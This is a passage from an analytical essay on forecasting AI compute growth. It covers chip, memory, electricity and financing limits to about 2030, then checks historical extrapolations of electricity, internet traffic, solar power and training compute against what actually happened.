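Erdil accepts that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. For forecasts of AI per person, this favours extrapolating the compute stock over the next few years, but being much more cautious about extrapolating trends in agents. Agents went from a minor share of OpenRouter's tokens to most of them in about a year.

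## Chips, money and electricity as limits

Continuing the 2.5× trend to 2030 would take far more memory chips, data centres, electricity and money than the AI industry has ever used. Memory chips are the scarcest of these in late 2026, but money would probably be the scarcest by the end of the decade.

### Memory and packaging

An AI chip needs logic dies (which do the arithmetic), high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging. A shortage of any one limits the number of finished chips.

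Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its most advanced logic. They could get more logic by outbidding phone makers, but they had to wait for new capacity to get more memory or packaging.

Chip packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC's packaging capacity grew from roughly 37,500 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 70,000 a month at the end of 2025, and memory became the tighter limit. The market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) grew about 1.9×, from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, well short of 2.5×.

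HBM output is slow to expand because the vertical connections through each stack's memory chips take up space. SemiAnalysis gives SK Hynix's HBM3 a density of 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, compared with 0.296 for the company's ordinary DDR4 memory. A factory that switches to HBM therefore produces much less memory from the same area of silicon, and it also needs special tools to make the connections.

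SK Hynix said in October 2026 that customers wanted more than twice as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as it could supply, and that its memory output was effectively sold out until 2029. The company expects the shortage to last until 2030, according to *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026), a Chinese report on its earnings call. In May, Epoch AI had reported that the bottleneck was expected to last through 2027.

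SK Hynix is selling customers five-year contracts, so it benefits if they expect a long memory shortage. But its operating margin reached 80% in the third quarter (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*), which it could hardly have earned if memory were easy to get.

Some customers are using HBM stacks with 8 layers instead of 12 to spread a limited supply of memory across more AI chips. The number of H100e could then grow faster than memory output, although chips with less memory would run fewer long agent sessions.

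Advanced logic capacity will probably be the next bottleneck. If compute grows 2.5× a year and chips become 1.35× as efficient each year, the total area of AI chips has to grow 1.85× a year. AI chips used 12% of advanced logic capacity in 2025, so at that rate they would need about three-quarters of 2025's capacity in 2028 and more than all of it in 2029. New factories will add capacity, but phones and PCs need some of it too. Dean's expectation that wafers would become the constraint after 2027 still looks reasonable.

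### Data centres and electricity

The largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, and the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That is growth of 2.3× a year, faster than the world's total AI power use would have to grow.

Plans for the next few years are slightly less ambitious when measured in compute. The computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months, and would reach about 5 million H100e by January 2028 if that trend continued. In Epoch AI's construction timelines, the largest site at that date is Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million. Companies may still announce larger sites, but they have little time to build them by then.

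*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft cut its planned capital spending for 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion because other companies delivered data-centre capacity late.

Connecting data centres to the electricity grid has been a more persistent problem than constructing the buildings. Developers have responded by generating power on site, usually with natural gas. For example, xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*).

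AI computing used tens of gigawatts worldwide in mid-2026, and data centres' power needs have been roughly doubling every year. Ostrovsky thinks that American AI data centres could need 100 gigawatts by 2030 and that supply will "probably" keep up. Epoch AI and the research institute EPRI had earlier estimated just over 50 gigawatts, according to Modern Power Systems.

Ostrovsky is optimistic mainly because electricity is cheap compared with chips. At $70 per megawatt-hour, a gigawatt of continuous power costs about $0.6 billion a year. The chips and buildings that use it cost around $45 billion, or $9 billion a year if they last five years. A company that can afford the hardware can therefore afford to pay double the usual price for electricity, which would raise its total costs by only about 6%.

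Data centres could also get more from the existing grid by using less power at peak times. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that cutting their yearly consumption by 0.25% in this way would free up 76 gigawatts of capacity. But the technical problems are significant, and operators would probably be doing this already if it were easy.

If AI compute grows 2.5× a year and its energy efficiency improves 1.4× a year, its power use grows about 1.8× a year. If the United States has 72% of the world's AI compute, its AI power use would pass 100 gigawatts in 2029. Electricity could therefore limit AI growth nationally at about that time, although individual projects already wait for grid connections.

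### How companies pay for it

Large cloud companies have paid for most of their data centres out of operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before any investment. In June 2026, Epoch AI fitted exponential trends to the accounts of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Their combined capital spending was growing about 70% a year and their operating cash flow about 23%, so spending was on track to pass cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

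That forecast was roughly right. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the five companies spent $556.9 billion in the first nine months of the year, against cash flow of $542.9 billion. Spending had never exceeded cash flow before in data going back to 2011. According to Advisor Perspectives (2026), it first did so in the second quarter, within the range Epoch AI got by varying the start date of its fit.

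The forecasts for individual companies were less accurate. The table shows the date on which Epoch AI's trends crossed for each company, next to that company's third-quarter free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital spending). The cash flow figures come from 王 (2026), *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, a Chinese report on the companies' results.

| Company | Crossing date on trend | Free cash flow, Q3 2026 |
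|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Mid-2026 | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | Early 2027 | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | Q3 2027 | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | Q3 2028 | +$18.6 billion |

Capital spending exceeded operating cash flow earlier than expected at both Alphabet and Meta. Alphabet's result included a $5.2 billion European Union fine and the cost of building up an inventory of AI chips to sell, but its free cash flow had also been negative in the second quarter. Oracle had passed the same point long before, and its capital spending in its 2026 fiscal year was 174% of its operating cash flow, according to CTech.

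When their free cash flow is negative, these companies can keep building by borrowing, selling shares or returning less money to shareholders. Ehsan reports that the five companies cut share buybacks by 83% to $13.6 billion. Alphabet raised about $41 billion from shares and debt, and Microsoft sold dollar bonds for the first time since 2017.

AI developers with less cash can borrow against future payments. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how investors committed $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the investors. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promises to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of that $30 billion carries 5.75% interest, compared with 8.5% for the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's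 support.

Other investors lent $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of data centres for Anthropic, and Google provided similar support. Lenders agreed to much of this financing when Anthropic's annualised revenue was still around $9 billion, so Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit for leading developers.

Anthropic is a favourable test case, however, because its revenue has grown faster than almost any other company's. The guarantees also concentrate risk in Broadcom, which could lose chip sales and have to cover Anthropic's debts at the same time if demand for AI fell sharply.

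Finance is more likely to become a limit later in the decade. If the five companies' capital spending kept growing at 70% and their operating cash flow at 23%, spending would reach about 2.6 times cash flow by late 2029. According to 王, the credit rating agency S&P expects large cloud companies' free cash flow to recover by 2029. That could happen only if spending slowed or revenue grew much faster.

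### What 2.5× growth would require

Rough calculations of cost and power show how demanding the central compute projection is. They use four assumptions:

- The world spends $1 trillion on AI chips and data centres in 2026, close to Epoch AI's estimate, and compute additions then grow 2.5× a year.
- Each dollar buys 1.3 times as much compute every year, which is the historical rate of improvement for AI chips.
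- The 15 million H100e running at the end of 2025 used about 20 gigawatts, including servers and buildings, and the power needed per H100e falls by a factor of 1.4 a year.
- World output grows 5% a year in dollars, from $120 trillion in 2026 to $146 trillion in 2030.

Annual spending in 2030 would then be

$1 trillion × (2.5 / 1.3)⁴ ≈ $13.7 trillion

or about 9% of world output. Power use at the end of 2030 would be

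20 gigawatts × (2.5 / 1.4)⁵ ≈ 360 gigawatts

or about 43 watts per person. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Spending in 2030 | Share of world output | Power at end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $13.7 trillion | 9% | 360 GW |
| Compute grows 2× a year | $5.6 trillion | 4% | 120 GW |
| Compute per dollar improves 1.5× a year | $7.7 trillion | 5% | 360 GW |
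| Compute per dollar does not improve | $39 trillion | 27% | 360 GW |
| Power per H100e falls by 1.2× a year | $13.7 trillion | 9% | 790 GW |

The growth factor matters most because it affects both results. Lowering it from 2.5× to 2× cuts spending by about 60% and power by two-thirds, but it also reduces compute per person in 2030 from 0.17 H100e to about 0.06.

Projected spending depends nearly as much on the assumed gain in compute per dollar. A gain of 1.3× a year may be too pessimistic, since compute additions have grown about 2.5× a year while large cloud companies' capital spending grew 70%. That implies gains closer to 1.5×, unless AI has been taking a growing share of their spending. But expensive memory could raise costs.

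Estimates of the cost per gigawatt provide a check. The central case adds about 160 gigawatts in 2030. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said that a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. At that price, the added capacity would cost $8 trillion, or 5% of world output. S&P Global (2026) estimates $25 to $30 billion per gigawatt, which would bring the cost to roughly 3% of world output. Anthropic's deals come to about $45 billion per gigawatt, which makes the S&P figure look low. A gigawatt should also become more expensive if chips' compute per watt keeps growing faster than their compute per dollar.

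Even 5% of world output would be extraordinary for one industry. Investment in computing infrastructure was 1.4% of American output in early 2026, after doubling during the AI boom. Epoch AI argues that spending could grow this much only if AI dramatically accelerated the economy. Otherwise, spending would probably have to fall behind the 2.5× path around 2028, when that path reaches $3.7 trillion.

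Plans for 2027 already seem to be a little below that path. The path requires spending to rise 92%, whereas SK Hynix expects cloud companies' capital spending to grow by more than 60%. If spending grows 60%, compute additions would grow about 2.1× if each dollar buys 1.3 times as much compute, or 2.4× if it buys 1.5 times as much.

The figure of 360 gigawatts is also well above most forecasts. In an International Energy Agency scenario described by Our World in Data, data centres use 3% of the world's electricity in 2030, and AI accounts for about half of that. If the world generates an average of 4,000 gigawatts by then, 360 gigawatts would be 9% of that, about six times the agency's share for AI. The consultancy McKinsey projects that all data centres could need 156 gigawatts, according to The Information.

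### Whether limits delay growth or stop it

Some forecasters think these limits will raise costs and slow growth without stopping it. The history of chip components supports this view, since TSMC expanded packaging within about a year after it became the main bottleneck. If growth slowed to 2× a year, the world would reach the total that the 2.5× projection gives for 2030 in mid-2032, about a year and a half late.

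Others expect investors to withdraw. They base this on how much the buildout now depends on outside money, as Phillips (2026) argues in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*. Meta's shares fell 7% in a day after its October results, and Alphabet's fell more than 12%. SK Hynix stopped considering a stock-market listing for its subsidiary Solidigm, partly because of volatile markets, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*. The rating agency Moody's has warned that spending plans could "threaten credit quality", according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending*.

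Contracts make a sudden stop in investment less likely. Fitzgerald reports that Alphabet alone had future purchase commitments of $924 billion at the end of September, and that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all plan to keep investing heavily. But such commitments would make a reversal more costly, because companies would have to keep paying for chips after demand weakened.

Local opposition is a more recent threat. Compute Forecast's *US Midterms 2026, Part 1* (2026) estimates that 46 to 70 gigawatts of planned data centres in seven American states could be delayed beyond 2030 or never open. More than half of that capacity is in Texas. Projects already under construction face much less risk, so opposition would mostly affect the later years of a forecast to 2030.

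The effect depends on how fast everyone else is building. Losing 46 to 70 gigawatts would delay growth by only three or four months if world AI power were on course for 360 gigawatts in 2030, but by one and a half to two and a half years if it were on course for 120 gigawatts. These are upper estimates, because developers could move some projects to other states or countries and would have abandoned others anyway.

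The evidence suggests that these limits are more likely to delay the build-out than to stop it, at least until 2028, because companies have already ordered much of the hardware and started many of the buildings. It is much harder to rule out a loss of financing in 2028 or later, which could turn a gradual slowdown into a fall in the amount of compute being added.

### Telling a supply limit from saturation

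If growth in the compute stock slows, forecasters will need to know whether the cause is limited supply or saturated demand. The stock could follow the same flattening curve in either case. When supply is the limit, people want more computing than companies can provide, so prices stay high and growth can speed up again once capacity arrives. If demand is saturated, extra capacity sits idle and prices fall because people already have as much computing as they want.

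| Observation | Supply limit | Saturation |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly rent for a given chip | High or rising | Falling |
| Chips in data centres | Busy, with rationing at peak times | Often idle |
| Chip and memory suppliers | Long waiting lists and high margins | Cancelled orders and thin margins |
| Use after a price cut | Rises to fill the capacity | Hardly changes |

In 2026 these signs have pointed mainly to a supply limit. Epoch AI found in May that hourly rents for AI chips had risen about 30% that year. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic's paying customers faced usage limits and outages because its servers could not keep up with demand.

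Usage limits are weaker evidence than rents. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* explains that a customer who uses AI ten times as much costs the provider roughly ten times as much, but a subscriber pays the same monthly fee. A provider might therefore limit heavy subscribers even if it had plenty of spare chips. Orders can also overstate demand, because buyers who fear a shortage often ask for more than they need.

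The price of a token is a poor guide to whether compute is scarce, because better models and software can lower it even during a shortage. The hourly rent for a particular chip is a better guide. It normally falls as faster chips arrive, so a rise while companies are installing record amounts of new hardware is strong evidence of unmet demand.

A financing reversal could look like either a supply limit or a demand limit. If investors stopped paying for new data centres while existing ones were full, rents would stay high and lack of money would limit supply. But if AI developers had been selling services below cost, losing their investors would force them to raise prices, and some of the apparent demand would disappear. Chips would then sit idle even though people still wanted the services at the old price.

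Overbuilding could also cause a temporary glut. The best way to distinguish this from saturated demand is to see how much use grows after prices fall. If lower prices quickly attracted new users, companies would have built too early, and growth could resume. If the price of renting computing fell by half and use barely changed, demand would be close to saturation, at least for what AI systems could do at the time.

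## How past extrapolations turned out

Past extrapolations of growth in electricity, internet traffic and solar power are now old enough to check. Some predicted that growth would last far longer than it did, and others predicted that it would level off far too early.

### American electricity in the 1970s

American electricity sales grew 7.1% a year from 1946 to 1972, doubling every ten years. *Commission Treatment of Overcapacity in the Electric Power Industry* (Kaufman, Kelly and Hemphill, 1984) reports that most people who studied the industry expected this growth to continue, and that utilities planned their power stations accordingly. Electricity had been getting cheaper for most of that period. Oil prices jumped in 1973, and in 1974 electricity cost 24% more than the year before and sales fell for the first time since the Second World War.

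Growth never returned to 7%. Utilities generated 1,901 billion kilowatt-hours in 1975. If the old trend of 7.1% a year had continued, they would have generated about 10,600 billion in 2000, nearly three times the actual figure of about 3,800 billion.

Most forecasters lowered their growth rates after the oil shock, but not by enough. Lane (1977), in *Consensus Forecast of U.S. Electricity Supply and Demand to the Year 2000*, forecast 6,200 billion kilowatt-hours for 2000, which implies growth of 4.8% a year. Actual growth was about 2.8%. Over 25 years, that difference of two percentage points a year made the forecast 63% too high. It implied about 22,000 kilowatt-hours per American, while the actual figure was a little over 13,000.

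Forecasts of total energy use went wrong in much the same way. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) compares several of them with actual use. The table includes three of these: a 1963 study by the research institute Resources for the Future, a 1972 government forecast by Walter Dupree and James West, and a 1979 forecast by the economists Edward Hudson and Dale Jorgenson. The last two rows are Lane's.

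| Forecast of US use in 2000 | Year made | Predicted | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, Resources for the Future | 1963 | 141 exajoules | 103 | +37% |
| Energy, Dupree and West | 1972 | 201 exajoules | 103 | +95% |
| Energy, Hudson and Jorgenson | 1979 | 168 exajoules | 103 | +63% |
| Electricity, Lane | 1976 | 6,200 billion kWh | 3,800 | +63% |
| Nuclear electricity, Lane | 1976 | 4,160 billion kWh | 750 | +450% |

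The oldest forecast, by Resources for the Future, came closest, but partly by luck. It assumed steady growth at a rate that was too slow for the 1960s and too fast for the 1970s. The two errors cancelled out in 1980, much as offsetting errors helped Dean's forecast of AI compute for the end of 2025. After 1980, the forecast was too high by a growing amount.

Hudson and Jorgenson's energy forecast is a problem for critics who want causal models in place of trend lines. Their model related energy use to prices and the economy. The oil and electricity prices they assumed for 2000 were about right, but the forecast was still more than 60% too high. Craig and colleagues cite later work showing that models of this type match actual energy use only if prices are set several times higher than they were. The models didn't allow for how much more efficiently people would learn to use energy. Craig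 and colleagues also cite a study of utility forecasts from 1972 to 1982 in which such models did no better than trend lines and judgement.

A forecast of one component can be much worse than the forecast of the total, as happened with nuclear power. Lane expected nuclear plants to supply two-thirds of American electricity in 2000, but they supplied about a fifth. Forecasting AI chats and agents separately carries a similar risk, even if separating them is a good idea.

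Averaging many forecasts didn't help either. A companion study, *Consensus Forecast of U.S. Energy Supply and Demand to the Year 2000* (Lane, 1977), collected 14 forecasts that assumed historical growth would continue. Their average for 2000 was 192 quadrillion British thermal units, about twice the actual figure. Most forecasters at the time were extrapolating past trends in some form, so they all erred in the same direction.

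#### How long the error lasted

Hudson's *Analysis of Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand* (1993) reports that the utilities surveyed by the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC) lowered their combined forecast of electricity demand every year from 1977 to 1987. Their ten-year growth forecast fell from as high as 5.7% a year to about 2% by the early 1990s. A forecaster who revises in the same direction ten times in a row is probably giving too much weight to the old trend.

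National Economic Research Associates' *NERC summary load forecasts* examined the forecasts from 1974 to 1983 and suggested two likely reasons they were too high. The economy grew more slowly than expected, and the utilities either failed to see that higher electricity prices would last or underestimated how much customers would respond to them.

The mistake was expensive because power stations take years to build. Utilities usually aim for about 20% more capacity than they need at the yearly peak. Kaufman and colleagues calculate that utilities had 39% more in 1982, even excluding unavailable plants. Utilities also cancelled a number of plants they had planned or started. AI companies could likewise end up with too much capacity if they order chips and buildings for growth that doesn't happen.

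World electricity use followed a similar path. BNN Bloomberg (2021) describes a United Nations forecast from the 1950s that assumed use would grow by more than 7% a year until 1975, slightly less than it actually did. For the rest of the century, the assumed growth rate was almost two percentage points too high. As a result, the forecast was 7% too low for 1975 and almost 49% too high for 2000. Even two decades of fairly accurate forecasts are therefore limited evidence about how long a trend will last.

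Some forecasters predicted the slowdown with a saturation argument. By the late 1970s, nearly every household in California's Sacramento valley had air conditioning. The California Energy Commission reasoned that air conditioners could not add much more to demand there, and it correctly predicted slower growth in electricity use. Craig and colleagues point out that the argument could have failed if people had built larger houses or cooled them more. It worked because the Commission applied it to one use with a clear limit, so it did not have to guess a limit for electricity use in general.

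### Internet traffic that doubled every 100 days

In the late 1990s, executives and officials often repeated that internet traffic was doubling every three or four months. The best-known version of the claim was a doubling every 100 days, or growth of about 12.6× a year. In *off-topic: summary on Internet traffic growth myths*, Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T, later linked that version to the telecommunications company WorldCom and its subsidiary UUNet.

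Odlyzko, in *Internet growth*, estimated that traffic on the main American networks grew about 100% a year, with a range of 70% to 150%, both in the early 1990s and again from 1997. Traffic had doubled every three or four months for a short time in 1995 and 1996, and people kept quoting that rate for years after it had ended.

Odlyzko shows that anyone could easily have checked the claim that traffic was doubling every three months. The main American network carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994. Doubling every three months means growing 16-fold each year, or almost 17-million-fold in six years, so traffic would have reached about 240 million terabytes a month by the end of 2000. Each of 500 million users would have had to account for 1.5 million bits a second, day and night. Most of them had modems that carried at most 28,000 bits a second, and typically used them for less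 than an hour a day.

Actual traffic at the end of 2000 was about 20,000 to 35,000 terabytes a month, so the projection was 7,000 to 12,000 times too high. It was wrong because its growth rate came from an unusual two-year period, and companies published too little data for outsiders to correct it easily.

The exaggerated rate influenced investment. The head of the network operator Level 3 told analysts in 2000 that the supply of optical fibre in the United States could not possibly meet demand, and cited the doubling as proof. But capacity was growing faster than traffic. Traffic on the link between the Swiss academic network and the United States rose 88% a year from 1996 to early 2001, while capacity rose 165% a year. The link had been badly congested, but when the operators tripled its capacity at the end of 1998, traffic growth increased only slightly and briefly.

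Odlyzko still relied on trends, but he replaced a bad one with a better one, measured over a decade and on many separate networks. The rush for H100s in 2023 can distort trends in AI compute much as the surge of 1995 and 1996 distorted beliefs about internet traffic.

### Computers and the electricity grid

In a 1999 Forbes article, *Dig more coal – the PCs are coming*, Peter Huber and Mark Mills mistakenly estimated that the internet already used about 8% of American electricity and that all computers and related equipment used 13%. They thought it reasonable to project that the digital economy would use half of the grid's output within a decade.

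Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked the estimate against measurements of real equipment and found that the figure for the internet was about eight times too high. Huber and Mills had assumed that a typical computer and its peripherals drew about 1,000 watts, but the true figure was closer to 150. A later estimate by the same laboratory put all office and network equipment at about 2% of American electricity use, or 3% with telecommunications equipment and the manufacture of electronics. Data centres were using about 2% in 2010, the end of the decade covered by Huber and Mills's forecast.

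Huber and Mills therefore started their forecast too high, and they also wrongly expected electricity use to follow the spread of computers. The number of computers did rise quickly, but Koomey found that the calculations a computer could do per kilowatt-hour had been doubling about every 1.6 years for decades. Laptops and flat screens also replaced equipment that used much more power. Electricity use can grow much more slowly than computing, so a forecast of computing can't be used as a forecast of electricity use.

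Forecasts of high electricity use by computers can still be right. AI's power use is rising quickly because its compute has been growing faster than chips' energy efficiency. But anyone converting H100e into gigawatts, or tokens into useful work, has to measure the conversion rate and allow for it to change.

### Solar power

The International Energy Agency made the opposite error with solar power. In the central scenario of its 2010 *World Energy Outlook*, world solar capacity reached 180 gigawatts in 2024. Actual capacity passed that level around the beginning of 2015 and was roughly 2,000 gigawatts by the end of 2024, about eleven times as much.

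The agency repeated the error for years. Each new edition started from a higher level because companies had installed more panels than expected, but the agency still assumed that yearly installations would stay about the same or fall. It describes these projections as scenarios that show the effects of stated policies, not as forecasts, and many governments did later adopt stronger policies. The agency also expected costs to fall much more slowly than they did. Cheaper panels led to more sales, and larger production made panels cheaper still, a feedback that projections of flat installations left out.

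A simple trend line would have been wrong too. World solar capacity was about 40 gigawatts at the end of 2010, after growing about 50% a year for five years. Continuing at that rate would have given nearly 12,000 gigawatts in 2024, six times the actual total, because growth averaged about 32% a year. The agency's forecast was off by a factor of eleven, so the trend line was closer in proportional terms.

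Solar power is good evidence against assuming that growth will soon stop just because it has been fast. Growth in solar power, like growth in mobile data, slowed a great deal but did not stop. The outcome fell between a continued trend and a plateau, so a forecaster who chose either one would have been wrong.

### How errors grow with time

A fair test of how often extrapolation works applies one rule to many technologies and counts all the results. Famous failures can't show this, because people remember the largest errors. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) ran such a test on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, plastics and beer. For each year in the data, it forecast costs up to 20 years ahead using only the previous six years of costs, then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

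Their method treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here yₜ is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change in y (the drift), and nₜ is a random shock. The forecast for τ years ahead is the latest log cost plus τ times the estimated drift. The estimated drift is the total change in y over the sample divided by the number of years.

The usual trend line is

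yₜ = y₀ + μt + eₜ

The two equations look alike, and without randomness both give a straight line on a logarithmic scale. They differ in how long a shock lasts. With a fitted line, the forecaster expects the year after a bad one to be back on the line. In a random walk the shock is permanent, because each year starts from where the last one ended. If a factory fire raises the cost of a chip by 20%, a random walk forecast stays 20% higher in all later years unless another shock reverses it.

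Shocks therefore accumulate, and the range of likely outcomes widens with time. If the forecaster estimates the drift from m yearly changes, the average squared error after τ years is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. The first term, τ, comes from new shocks along the way. The second term comes from getting the drift slightly wrong, which matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. The table gives the typical size of the error, which is the square root of this expression, as a multiple of K.

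| Years ahead | Drift from 5 yearly changes | Drift from 16 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 6.7 |

A fitted line gives false precision because its interval leaves out most of this growth in error. The interval covers uncertainty about the slope and some scatter around the line, but it is calculated as if the scatter never accumulates. If the data happen to lie close to a line, the interval can be very narrow even for a date far outside their range. Epoch AI's 90% interval for growth in compute additions had this weakness, and the next estimate fell below the interval.

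Farmer and Lafond found that errors grew with the forecast horizon in about the way their formula predicts. The errors were larger than the simple version of the formula implies because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Allowing for this roughly doubled the expected squared errors, which then matched the actual ones well at nearly all horizons. For forecasts more than 11 years ahead, there was some sign that progress was slower than predicted.

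One forecast of solar panel prices had a wide range even though it used 33 years of data, far more than anyone has for AI chips. Panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and the price had been falling about 10% a year since 1980. Continuing that trend gives about $0.15 in 2030, but the forecast's 95% range runs from about $0.02 to $1.18, with a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

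*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) develops this approach by relating cost to total production so far instead of time. It also compares past projections of solar costs with the outcome. Across 2,905 projections from energy models, costs were expected to fall by an average of 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, and by no more than 6% a year in any projection, but they fell 15% a year. Extrapolating past costs would have been more accurate than the modellers' own assumptions about technology, many of which included explicit limits on how cheap panels could get.

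#### Costs are not quantities

These results support extrapolating costs more than extrapolating AI per person. Both studies deal mainly with technology costs, and cost trends may well be steadier than trends in use. Engineers can keep making a product cheaper in many small ways, but how much of it people buy also depends on their incomes, their habits and whether they already have enough.

The choice of technologies also flatters the method somewhat. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the full period. One of these was nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster in the 1960s could not have known to leave it out. (Experts did no better, since their forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.)

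Even so, the formula gives a rough idea of how uncertain a forecast of AI compute should be. Suppose that growth averages 2.5× a year and that the yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 0.3 in natural logarithms, so that in about two years out of three growth is between 1.9× and 3.4×. If the forecaster has three years of growth to go on, the typical error after five years is

0.3 × √(5 + 25/3) ≈ 1.1

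which is a factor of three in either direction. The central projection of 0.17 H100e per person at the end of 2030 would then have a two-in-three range of about 0.06 to 0.5. The figure of 0.3 is only an assumption. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies also had larger shocks, so if compute behaves like the costs they studied, the true range is probably wider.

### AI training compute

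Few AI forecasts are old enough to check against what happened. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, list this shortage among the field's main weaknesses, although they think trends in compute have real predictive value. Training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, is one of the few quantities with forecasts that can be checked.

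OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown 11.5× a year. OpenAI gave reasons to think the trend could continue for a while, and many people quoted the rate as if it were a law.

Ryan Carey replied the same year, in *Interpreting AI Compute Trends*, that developers could not afford to sustain the trend for long. The price of computing was falling much more slowly than training runs were growing, so spending had to rise almost as fast as compute. Carey concluded that the trend could last at most another 3.5 to 10 years. Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser made a similar argument in 2022, in a report also called *AI and Compute*. They calculated that if the trend continued, the largest training run would cost as much as US GDP by 2026, and expected growth to slow.

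The critics were right about the 3.4-month doubling trend, which had stopped before any of them wrote about it. Training AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play Go, took about 2 × 10²³ operations in 2017, and training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ in 2020. At OpenAI's rate, the record would have grown several hundredfold between the two. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Extending OpenAI's 2018 trend from AlphaGo Zero to that date would have overestimated the record by a factor of more than 50,000.

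But growth continued, and Epoch AI finds that training compute for leading language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. At that rate, it rose about 280-fold between January 2022, when Lohn and Musser's report came out, and the release of Grok 4. Anyone who concluded from the cost argument that training runs were near their maximum size would have made an error like the International Energy Agency's.

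The trend of 11.5× compute growth a year broke, while the 5× trend has lasted longer, because the faster trend required spending to rise much more quickly. If each dollar buys 1.3 times as much compute every year, developers must spend about nine times as much each year to sustain 11.5× growth, but a little under four times as much to sustain 5×. They were able to fund the slower trend because AI started to earn large revenues, which neither the trend line nor the cost argument had included. A cost argument can show that a growth rate must fall, but it is little help in predicting the new rate. This limitation also applies to the calculation that compute growth of 2.5× a year would cost 9% of world output by 2030.

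The 5× trend can't continue indefinitely either. The world's stock of AI compute has been growing at closer to 2.5× a year, so unless training runs get longer, the largest run would need a share of that stock that doubles every year, making it 16 times as large after four years. Growth in training compute will therefore probably slow towards the growth rate of the stock, even if the stock stays on trend.
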